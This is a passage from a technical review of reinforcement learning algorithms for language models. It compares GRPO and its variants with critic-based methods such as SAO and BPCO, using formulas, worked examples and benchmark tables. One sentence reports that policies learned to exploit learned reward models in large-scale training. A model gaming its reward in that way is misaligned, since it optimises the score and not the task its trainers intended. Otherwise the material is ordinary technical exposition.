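The first stage averages out some of the noise in the individual updates. But the answers become more off-policy with each update, so the second stage moves the policy back towards the one that generated them. When the policy's entropy changes abruptly, SFPO sets $\alpha$ to zero for the rest of the run and becomes ordinary GRPO.

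Wang and colleagues compared how much each method needed to reach GRPO's best accuracy in mathematics.

| Model | Reduction in rollouts | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.21 times | 2.62 times |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.50 times | 2.65 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.93 times | 4.19 times |

Training time fell less than the number of rollouts because SFPO makes more updates on each batch. With $K = 3$, one of the tested settings, each batch gets four updates. Using 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer rollouts would then leave the total number of updates similar to GRPO's, between 20 per cent lower and 25 per cent higher.

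The difference between the final models is smaller than one might expect from these ratios. GRPO improves slowly as it approaches its best score, so a method with slightly higher accuracy passes that score much earlier. Averaged over six mathematics tests, SFPO's final accuracy was only 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points higher than GRPO's.

When the answers were reused without the move back, accuracy rose at first and then declined, especially with many updates per batch. Clipping was active throughout but did not prevent the decline.

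Wang and colleagues' results show that slow training is not unique to PPO, since GRPO used several times as many rollouts as necessary even without a critic. Wang and colleagues did not test PPO with a critic, so their results do not show whether PPO or GRPO is faster.

### The compute at stake

The GPU-hours behind Lambert's ratios for DeepSeek-R1 and Beam, and his figures for a newer model, show how much compute these inefficiencies now affect.

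| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 (estimate) |

Thinking Machines, which developed Inkling 2 Small, published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert estimated that number. The models also ran on different types of GPU, so the ratios are more comparable across models than the hours.

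The same trend appears in companies' total compute. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Lambert reproduces, pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5 to 55 per cent. The figures for the most recent quarters are the least certain.

GPU-hours overstate how much computation reinforcement learning does, because GPUs do relatively little arithmetic while they generate text. But a laboratory pays for the hours whether or not the hardware is busy. Beam's training produced more than 100 million rollouts, which took an average of about four GPU-minutes or less each. A 60 per cent reduction, like the one truncated PPO achieved over ordinary PPO, would save about 4.3 million GPU-hours, more than all of Beam's pretraining used. The real saving would probably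 be smaller, since a run of that size is unlikely to wait for its longest answers anyway.

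## Methods that replace the critic with group averages

A critic uses about as much memory as the policy and can still fail to distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones. But removing it without substituting another baseline makes the updates very noisy. The most common substitute is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Researchers first argued for using this average in preference training, about a year before DeepSeek-R1.

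### The argument from a good starting point

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO addresses a problem, noisy gradient estimates, that is minor for language models. An agent that starts from random behaviour gets very noisy estimates, so using a critic to reduce the noise is worthwhile even if it adds some bias. A pretrained language model already writes sensible text, and at most positions it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens.

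Near-certain tokens add little noise to the policy gradient. In a choice between two tokens, with the log-odds as the only parameter, the average squared gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens. This is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the argument by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with PPO, setting $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell with each lower value. Clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and turning it off did no harm.

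Answers in these experiments averaged about 100 tokens or fewer, and longer answers contain many more uncertain tokens. If one token in 20 is uncertain, a 48-token summary contains about two uncertain tokens and a 24,000-token chain of thought contains 1,200.

### Baselines without a critic

Ahmadian and colleagues went back to REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992, and treated the whole answer as one action. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with reward $R$ and baseline $b$, the update follows

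$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Methods without a critic differ mainly in how they choose $b$:

- REINFORCE, in the version they tested, uses the average of all rewards so far in training. This number is the same for every prompt, so it takes no account of difficulty.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others.
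- ReMax uses the reward of the greedy answer, which the policy writes by always choosing the likeliest token. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this as the method's typical baseline. It costs one extra answer per prompt.
- REINFORCE++, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REINFORCE++*, subtracts the average over the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It works with a single answer per prompt. A variant for reasoning tasks subtracts the average for each prompt first.

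GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the advantage of answer $i$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2$$

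Every token in the answer gets this same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other seven. For a correct answer, one of those seven is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or +0.86. For a wrong answer, two are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7, or −0.29.

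The table's entries for the other methods depend on two more assumptions: half of all answers are correct, both in the batch and over training so far, and the greedy answer to this problem is wrong.

| Method | Baseline | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| REINFORCE++, basic version | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| ReMax | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 1/7 or 2/7 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
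| GRPO | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO and GRPO agree more closely than their numbers suggest. GRPO's average includes the answer it judges, but this only shrinks the difference by a constant factor:

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\right)$$

The learning rate can absorb that factor. What sets GRPO apart from RLOO is the division by $\sigma$, which differs from prompt to prompt.

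A group does not have to be large to give a good baseline. Subtracting the average reward of the other $G-1$ answers, rather than the exact expected reward, increases the variance of the advantage by a factor of $1 + 1/(G-1)$. The increase is 100 per cent with two answers in the group, 14 per cent with eight and 7 per cent with 16.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 77.9 per cent of the time after RLOO with four answers per prompt, 70.7 per cent after REINFORCE and 67.6 per cent after PPO. When Llama was trained on dialogue, the win rates were 64.1, 55.3 and 32.0 per cent respectively. But PPO's dialogue replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run had probably gone wrong, and the summarisation result is the fairer comparison.

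### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is all correct or all wrong is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this is under 1 per cent when $p$ is 0.5, 43 per cent when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92 per cent when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. Even with 64 answers, it is 53 per cent when $p$ is 0.01.

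A critic would not automatically help. At $\lambda = 1$, an accurate critic would predict about 0.01 at the start of such a problem, so the opening tokens of each failed answer would get an advantage of only −0.01. The critic would provide a more useful training signal only if its predictions showed which failed answers had come close to success and where they went wrong.

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

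Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They wanted to avoid the memory and compute that a critic requires. They also argued that a critic is hard to train accurately at every token when only the last token gets a reward.

GRPO originally scored answers with a learned reward model rather than verifiable rewards. Shao and colleagues thought comparisons within a group suited such models, which are trained on comparisons. For each question, the policy generated 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on competition problems and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on school word problems.

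*DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and *Nature* published that September, applied GRPO on a far larger scale. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, skipping supervised training on demonstrations. The model's rewards came from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, later raised to 65,536. Over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

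DeepSeek's researchers also argued against a critic because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer. A reasoning model often checks and revises its work, so it may later discard what it wrote early on. If the opening of an answer doesn't affect the result, though, the best prediction at that point is the problem's average success rate. A critic can learn that rate as well as a group can measure it, so the argument is weaker than it looks. Still, a critic probably adds little early in an answer, which makes a second large network harder to justify.

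They also noted that PPO's KL penalty may discourage long answers. In their small test, a well-tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so their case rested largely on the resources needed to run and tune PPO.

DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage involved little clipping because $\epsilon$ was set to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. When applied to single tokens, this setting lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before its gradient vanishes. The lower limit on the probability ratio becomes −9, which has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. The researchers warned that a low $\epsilon$ cuts off the gradients of many tokens, while a high one may make training unstable.

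### Length bias

GRPO's objective, without its KL term, averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\ell_{i,1} + \ell_{i,2} + \dots + \ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}\right]$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of answer $i$, computed with that answer's advantage $\hat{A}_i$.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced two biases to this formula. One comes from dividing by the answer's length $|y_i|$. In the example with eight answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.00058 per token if the answer has 1,000 tokens but −0.000058 if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly, and the policy comes to favour long answers when it is wrong and short ones when it is correct.

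*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds evidence that wrong answers are largely responsible. With a simpler training method, a model that learned from both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct answers.

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum length and drops the division by $\sigma$. The result is PPO's clipped objective with an advantage equal to RLOO's up to a constant factor. They compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

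This result weakens the popular view that longer answers are a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias may also have lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, but this is uncertain because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one probability ratio for the whole answer and does not divide by length.

Dropping the critic did not cause the length bias. Liu and colleagues found that all five open PPO implementations they examined, including verl and Open-Reasoner-Zero, also divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not include this division. They think programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every context has the same length.

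### Difficulty bias

The other bias comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is smallest when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. The table shows the sum of the absolute advantages of eight answers, a rough measure of how strongly a prompt affects the update.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | GRPO: total | Dr. GRPO: correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO: total |
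|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 5.3 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 6.9 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 4 |

The bias gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, but only for the rarer outcome in each group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the bias without this qualification. Evenly balanced prompts still have the largest total effect under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, though the difference is smaller under GRPO. A prompt with one correct answer has 66 per cent of the effect of a balanced one under GRPO and 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO.

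With large groups, one can work out what GRPO maximises instead of the average success rate. The unbiased gradient for a prompt is $\nabla p$, where $p$ is its success rate. Dividing by $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

On this scale, raising a success rate from 1 to 2 per cent counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. Whether that is a fault depends on the goal, since a laboratory may well want extra progress on its hardest problems.

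*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows the possible advantage in a simulation with 6,000 prompts. GRPO moved relatively faster than Dr. GRPO on prompts near either extreme of difficulty, and it raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99 per cent. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not affect another. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also takes the opposite approach to Dr. GRPO, amplifying advantages according to difficulty.

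Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend when rewards can take more than two values. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but a small length penalty gives four of them 1.00 and the other four 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong. Kassenaar and colleagues removed the division for this reason when they trained their model to choose how long to think.

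Hu, Liu and colleagues warn that advantages can explode when rewards in a group are nearly equal. However, no advantage in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.65 for eight answers. The danger is that trivial differences in reward get as much weight as meaningful ones. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports near-tied groups, sudden jumps in gradient size and drifting answer lengths with ordinary GRPO. Its final experiments used Dr. GRPO.

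Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem, because every prompt then gets the same divisor. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested their group variant of REINFORCE++ on a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with Python. The model averaged 24.1 per cent across several competitions, against 22.6 per cent with GRPO. They also report that ScaleRL, a study with 16,000 GPU-hours of experiments, found batch-level division slightly better in efficiency and final performance.

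The REINFORCE++ paper's evidence that GRPO overfits is less convincing. The experiment used only 30 AIME problems from 2024 for training. GRPO scored 95 per cent on those and zero on the 2025 problems, while REINFORCE++ scored 71 and 2.5 per cent. On a 30-problem test, 2.5 per cent is less than one problem solved on average.

### DAPO's repairs

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which keeps generating answers to new prompts, discards every group in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and starts training only when the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to training, so this amounts to using a larger batch whenever many groups are unanimous. If half are, each batch needs twice as many rollouts.

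The team argues that the extra rollouts need not slow training, because the longest answers determine the generation time. That holds when generation and training take turns, but in asynchronous systems extra rollouts should add time.

*DAPO* also changes how the loss weights tokens. Its token-level loss divides by the total number of tokens in all answers, so a token counts equally in short and long answers. The team had seen gibberish and repetition in very long answers, which GRPO's averaging penalised too weakly. Unlike Dr. GRPO, *DAPO* keeps the division by the group's standard deviation.

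Two further changes deal with answers that hit the length limit. Scoring these answers as failures can punish sound reasoning for being unfinished, so the team first excluded them from the loss. It later added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

The team added the changes one after another to GRPO and tested each version on AIME 2024.

| Version | AIME 2024, per cent |
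|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + truncated answers excluded | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, although the size of each gain may have depended on the order in which the team added the changes. The token-level loss raised accuracy by only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

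*DAPO* scored higher than the 47 per cent that DeepSeek's GRPO run reached from the same base model, and it took half as many training steps. The compute saving was probably smaller, because dynamic sampling uses extra rollouts for each step. DeepSeek's run scored 17 points more than the *DAPO* team's own GRPO baseline, so unpublished details of data and settings can matter almost as much as all of *DAPO*'s changes combined.

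### Whether GRPO narrows exploration

Researchers measure exploration partly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. *ReCo* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a model trained with GRPO beats the original model at small $k$ but only matches it or falls behind at large $k$.

This can happen even while average accuracy improves. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 5 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts, the original model solves both problems almost every time, but the trained model solves the second only 12 per cent of the time.

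*ReCo* blames the concentration of probability on reasoning paths that are already frequent. The policy gradient itself has this tendency. If each possible answer had its own parameter, the average push on an answer with probability $p_y$ would be

$$p_y\,(R_y - J)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. Suppose two different solutions are both correct, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, and everything else is wrong. Then $J$ is 0.22, and the pushes are 0.156 and 0.0156. Both solutions become more likely, but the common one pulls further ahead.

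*UpSkill* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time. A model trained by imitation would learn to say "yes" 70 per cent of the time, whereas one trained with GRPO would learn to say it every time, because that maximises the chance that a single attempt is right.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), GRPO made answers more alike, lowering all three measures of diversity on all six mathematics benchmarks. One measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on school word problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems. Less variety does no harm on problems that the model now solves reliably, so the loss of pass@k on hard problems is more worrying.

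*Guided-RLVR* (2026) found that two methods that add an exploration bonus produced less varied answers than plain GRPO. Its own method, which guides the model's exploration, increased both variety and pass@k. Longer answers did not explain most of the gain.

None of this shows that group averages cause the loss of variety. PPO with a perfect critic would follow the same policy gradient, and clipping limits increases in the probability of rare tokens with or without a critic. Many reasoning runs have also dropped the KL penalty, under which the optimal policy keeps equally good answers in their original proportions. Testing whether critics preserve more variety would require comparing PPO and GRPO with the same clipping and KL settings.

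### What is lost with the critic

A group average cannot assign credit to individual steps. If a correct answer includes a useless step, GRPO gives that step the same advantage of +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. These errors average out over many answers, because useless steps do not make success more likely, but this takes extra rollouts.

Shao and colleagues noted from the start that a single reward at the end "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics, and they also tried GRPO with a reward for each step. In this version, a second learned model scores the steps, GRPO normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, −1.2 and +0.3, their tokens get advantages of −0.4, −0.9 and +0.3.

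Scoring each step with a learned reward model restores some credit for single steps but again requires an extra network. DeepSeek-R1 rejects learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learned to exploit them in large-scale training.

GRPO also cannot learn from one rollout per prompt, because the group average would equal the single reward and the advantage would always be zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 16 rollouts per question, so each update of 512 rollouts covered only 32 different questions. Sampling a group uses the most resources for agents that need many minutes per attempt, and it is impossible when a situation cannot be repeated, as in a live conversation with a user.

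REINFORCE++ can use one answer per prompt, and this worked well in preference training. Hu, Liu and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, against 46.8 for GRPO with four answers per prompt. But an average over the whole batch does not account for differences in difficulty between prompts. A critic can account for them with a single rollout per prompt, which is one reason for the renewed interest in using critics to train agents.

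The strongest reply to these objections is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on AIME rose by 62 points after training with no critic and rewards only for final answers. This shows that the method can work, but not how efficient it is. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO only on a much smaller model, so nobody knows whether a good critic would have reached the same accuracy with fewer than 5.3 million answers.

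## Critics rebuilt for long reasoning and agent tasks

GRPO generates extra rollouts to avoid training a critic. This is reasonable when an answer takes a minute to write, but agents may work on one task for much longer. In 2026 several research groups went back to critics, mostly to learn from a single rollout per prompt, but they had to fix the critic first.

### Why groups suit agents badly

GRPO can't use a group of rollouts until the slowest one ends. If the time per rollout follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, the slowest of eight takes 54 minutes on average, because the expected maximum is the mean times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.72. If the policy changes every four minutes, the average rollout is five versions old when it ends but nearly 14 versions old when GRPO can use it.

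*Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for 500 training steps on eight GPUs. With four GPUs for generation and four for training, training on mathematics took 51.5 hours with GRPO and 31.8 hours with a critic and one rollout per prompt, even though the critic and the policy shared the training GPUs. Giving GRPO six GPUs for generation cut its time to 36.4 hours. Part of the remaining gap comes from GRPO's longer answers late in the run. But when the model could also use a Python interpreter, the critic method ended with the longer answers and still took 35.5 hours, against 39.6 hours for GRPO with the faster of its GPU splits.

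Some environments also allow only one attempt at a task, but a policy can learn from that attempt without a critic. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stores a success rate for each prompt, in which every past result loses an eighth of its weight with each new version of the policy. This method needs no second network, but it requires the same prompts to recur, whereas a critic can evaluate new ones. The first estimates also require rollouts before training starts.

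### SAO, the method behind GLM-5.2

Hou, Li and colleagues introduced single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO) in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). They report that SAO was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. They do not compare GLM-5.2 trained with and without SAO, so the evidence for SAO comes from experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

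Each SAO batch contains one rollout for each of 128 prompts, where GRPO would use eight rollouts for each of 16. In the mathematics runs, two-sided masking drops every token whose probability ratio is outside the range from 0.7 to 6. The remaining changes concern the critic:

- It trains on a large set of rollouts before reinforcement learning starts.
- It gets two updates for every policy update, so that it can keep up with the changing policy.
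- Its attention layers stay frozen. In pilot runs the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from those layers.
- Its advantages skip text that the environment wrote.

In an agent's rollout, the model's own tokens alternate with the output of its commands. Ordinary GAE would compute an error at every token of a long test log, although the model chose none of them. SAO connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

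$$\delta = r + V(\text{start of action } i+1) - V(\text{end of action } i)$$

The critic still receives the log as input. If the tests fail, its prediction at the start of the next action falls, which lowers the credit given to the action that led to the fall. Hou and colleagues also tried two versions with a single prediction for each turn. After 400 steps, the better one scored 87.3 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 per cent for predictions at every token.

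The table gives accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems, with Python available. The last row for GRPO gives results with the same masking as SAO.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, before its collapse | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
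| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and VAPO after about 90, even though VAPO has a critic and a length-adaptive $\lambda$. A critic alone therefore did not make asynchronous training stable. VAPO's ordinary clipping hardly ever took effect in that run. Masking raised GRPO's scores by 8 to 16 points, largely because training could continue, and SAO added about four more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the model fixed 23.0 per cent before training, 27.0 after GRPO with masking and 29.8 after SAO, which is 14 more bugs than with masked GRPO.

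SAO and masked GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps. The details of the critic also affected SAO's scores. With one critic update instead of two, SAO scored 95.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and 69.8 on BeyondAIME. Without frozen attention, it scored 90.6 and 74.5. Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's eight latest rewards gave 79.8 and 55.3, almost the same as without reinforcement learning. SPO++ maintains its stored success rates more carefully than this average, but Ruan and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters and did not compare it with a critic.

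Hou and colleagues also simulated a setting with one attempt per prompt and changing preferences. A judge model rewarded a cute writing style, then a melodramatic one, then a classical one. SAO recovered from each change faster than a method whose baseline was the average of the latest 128 rewards, because that average reflected the old preference for a while after each change.

### SAO without its pretrained critic

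Neither SAO's pretrained critic nor the procedure that produced it is public. In October 2026, Bai and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com published LiSAO, a reproduction of SAO without the pretrained critic. LiSAO's critic starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains alone for only ten steps. The team also proposes its own method, Li2SAO, which starts with groups of rollouts and later switches to single rollouts. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on three years of AIME problems.

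| Method | Without tools, step 100 | Without tools, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

GRPO did better on plain reasoning and LiSAO on tool use, though LiSAO started slowly on both. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow starts to the untrained critic. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with them, so its predictions were much worse than always guessing the average reward. Explained variance rose above zero only after 30 to 36 steps. This explains the slow start with tools better than the one without them, because without tools LiSAO fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues also suggest that a critic may add little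 to a group average when the solution takes a single turn.

LiSAO's win on tool use is weak evidence for critics, because it led by only 1.4 points on 90 problems and used two-sided masking while GRPO did not. Li2SAO's results suggest that the masking matters. At step 100, Li2SAO was still training its policy on group averages, so its critic had not yet affected the policy, but it already led GRPO by 7.4 points without tools. That lead must come from masking, another difference in the update rule, or chance.

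A general 30-billion-parameter model trained with LiSAO fixed 25.4 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 24.6 per cent with GRPO. For a model specialised in code, the figures were 53.2 and 52.8 per cent. GSPO, which has no critic, did better than LiSAO on both models, with 25.8 and 53.6 per cent. Li2SAO had the highest scores, at 27.2 and 54.2 per cent.

During its first phase, Li2SAO generates eight answers to each prompt and trains the critic on a different target, the reward minus the group's average:

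$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Subtracting the average stops the critic from reducing its error just by learning which problems are hard. The critic also ignores the tokens before two answers diverge, since which answer will succeed cannot be predicted from identical text. An extra loss term penalises the critic for rating a failed answer above a successful one.

Li2SAO switches to single rollouts once the critic has, for ten steps in a row, ranked at least 65 per cent of such pairs correctly and explained at least 20 per cent of the variance within groups. If that never happens, it switches at step 150. The switches came at steps 142 and 137. After the switch, the critic has to predict plain rewards again, so it must account for the difficulty of each problem, which the first phase had taught it to leave out. Accuracy on the training problems did not drop at the switch,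 so the critic apparently adapted quickly.

### Four changes to an ordinary critic

SAO needs compute-intensive pretraining, and Li2SAO needs groups until its critic is ready. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (August 2026), Qi and colleagues looked for faults in ordinary critic code. They used the test with 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a failure suggests a problem with the optimisation rather than a lack of ability.

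Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ when DPPO replaced PPO's clipping. Qi and colleagues then lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99 because training at that setting can stay stable only with a good critic.

Their first repair was to keep predictions within the range of possible rewards. A critic usually ends in a linear layer, which can output any number. If it predicts 1.3 when the highest reward is 1, even a correct answer has an advantage of −0.3 at $\lambda = 1$, and the update makes it less likely. Qi and colleagues pass the layer's output $z$ through an arctangent:

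$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right)$$

With this change alone, the unstable run at $\lambda = 0.99$ became stable and the training reward approached 1.

The second repair was to train the critic on the observed final reward, as VC-PPO does. Until then, the critic's high explained variance had been misleading, and a small calculation shows how far off it can be. Take a policy that solves every problem half the time, and a critic that predicts 0.9 for half of the problems and 0.1 for the rest, for no good reason, at every position in a 10,000-token answer. For a token $d$ places from the end, the usual target is

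$$\hat{V} = V + \lambda^{d}\,(R - V)$$

At $\lambda = 0.99$, the second term is negligible except in the last few hundred tokens, so almost all the targets are the critic's own predictions. Explained variance is about 99 per cent against these targets but −64 per cent against the actual rewards. It is therefore informative only when the targets are observed rewards.

The third change removed advantage normalisation, a step in many PPO programs that subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. As the policy approaches a perfect score, its advantages should shrink and the updates should fade. Normalisation prevents this. If 99 per cent of answers are correct and the critic predicts 0.99 throughout, correct answers have an advantage of +0.01 and wrong ones −0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalisation makes both about ten times as large. Subtracting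 the average can also turn a small positive advantage negative.

Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better. On a larger dataset the benefit was modest. In programming, however, Xu and colleagues had found that adding normalisation helped a poorly tuned PPO a great deal. Normalisation may help when the scale of the advantages is badly wrong, but may do harm once training is nearly finished.

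Finally, Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer. A small network given the answer 42 can more easily predict whether a calculation will reach it. An ideal critic would make the same predictions without being given the answer, because the problem already determines the answer. The policy never receives the reference answer, and the critic is not needed after training, so the finished model can be used without it.

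In the small test, this sped up learning, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. On about 40,300 problems, it improved training speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped a little, although only 7,300 of the problems had them. In a third task, a judge model scored open-ended answers against a list of criteria. Showing the critic those criteria raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

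The full method (BPCO) also uses a length-adaptive $\lambda$. Qi and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO, using the same number of rollouts and the same DPPO rule, so that only the advantages differed. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the larger dataset and with one 30-billion-parameter model. The two methods did about equally well with another 30-billion-parameter model. BPCO learned faster on open-ended answers, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. The comparison doesn't count the critic's compute and memory, and none of the tasks involved agents.

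### Truncated answers and noisy prompts

The rewards can also make a critic's estimates inaccurate. Many systems exclude answers that hit the length limit from the policy's training, as *DAPO* did at first. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that also excluding them from the critic's training changes what PPO optimises.

Let $C$ be the event that an answer finishes within the limit. A critic that trains only on finished answers learns $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average reward among those, and not the average over all answers. Treating the whole answer as one action, the policy's average update for a baseline $V$ is

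$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta \mid C\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - V\big)\,\nabla\log P(C)$$

The last term encourages the policy to finish. If the critic has learned $V = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, that term is zero, and nothing discourages truncation.

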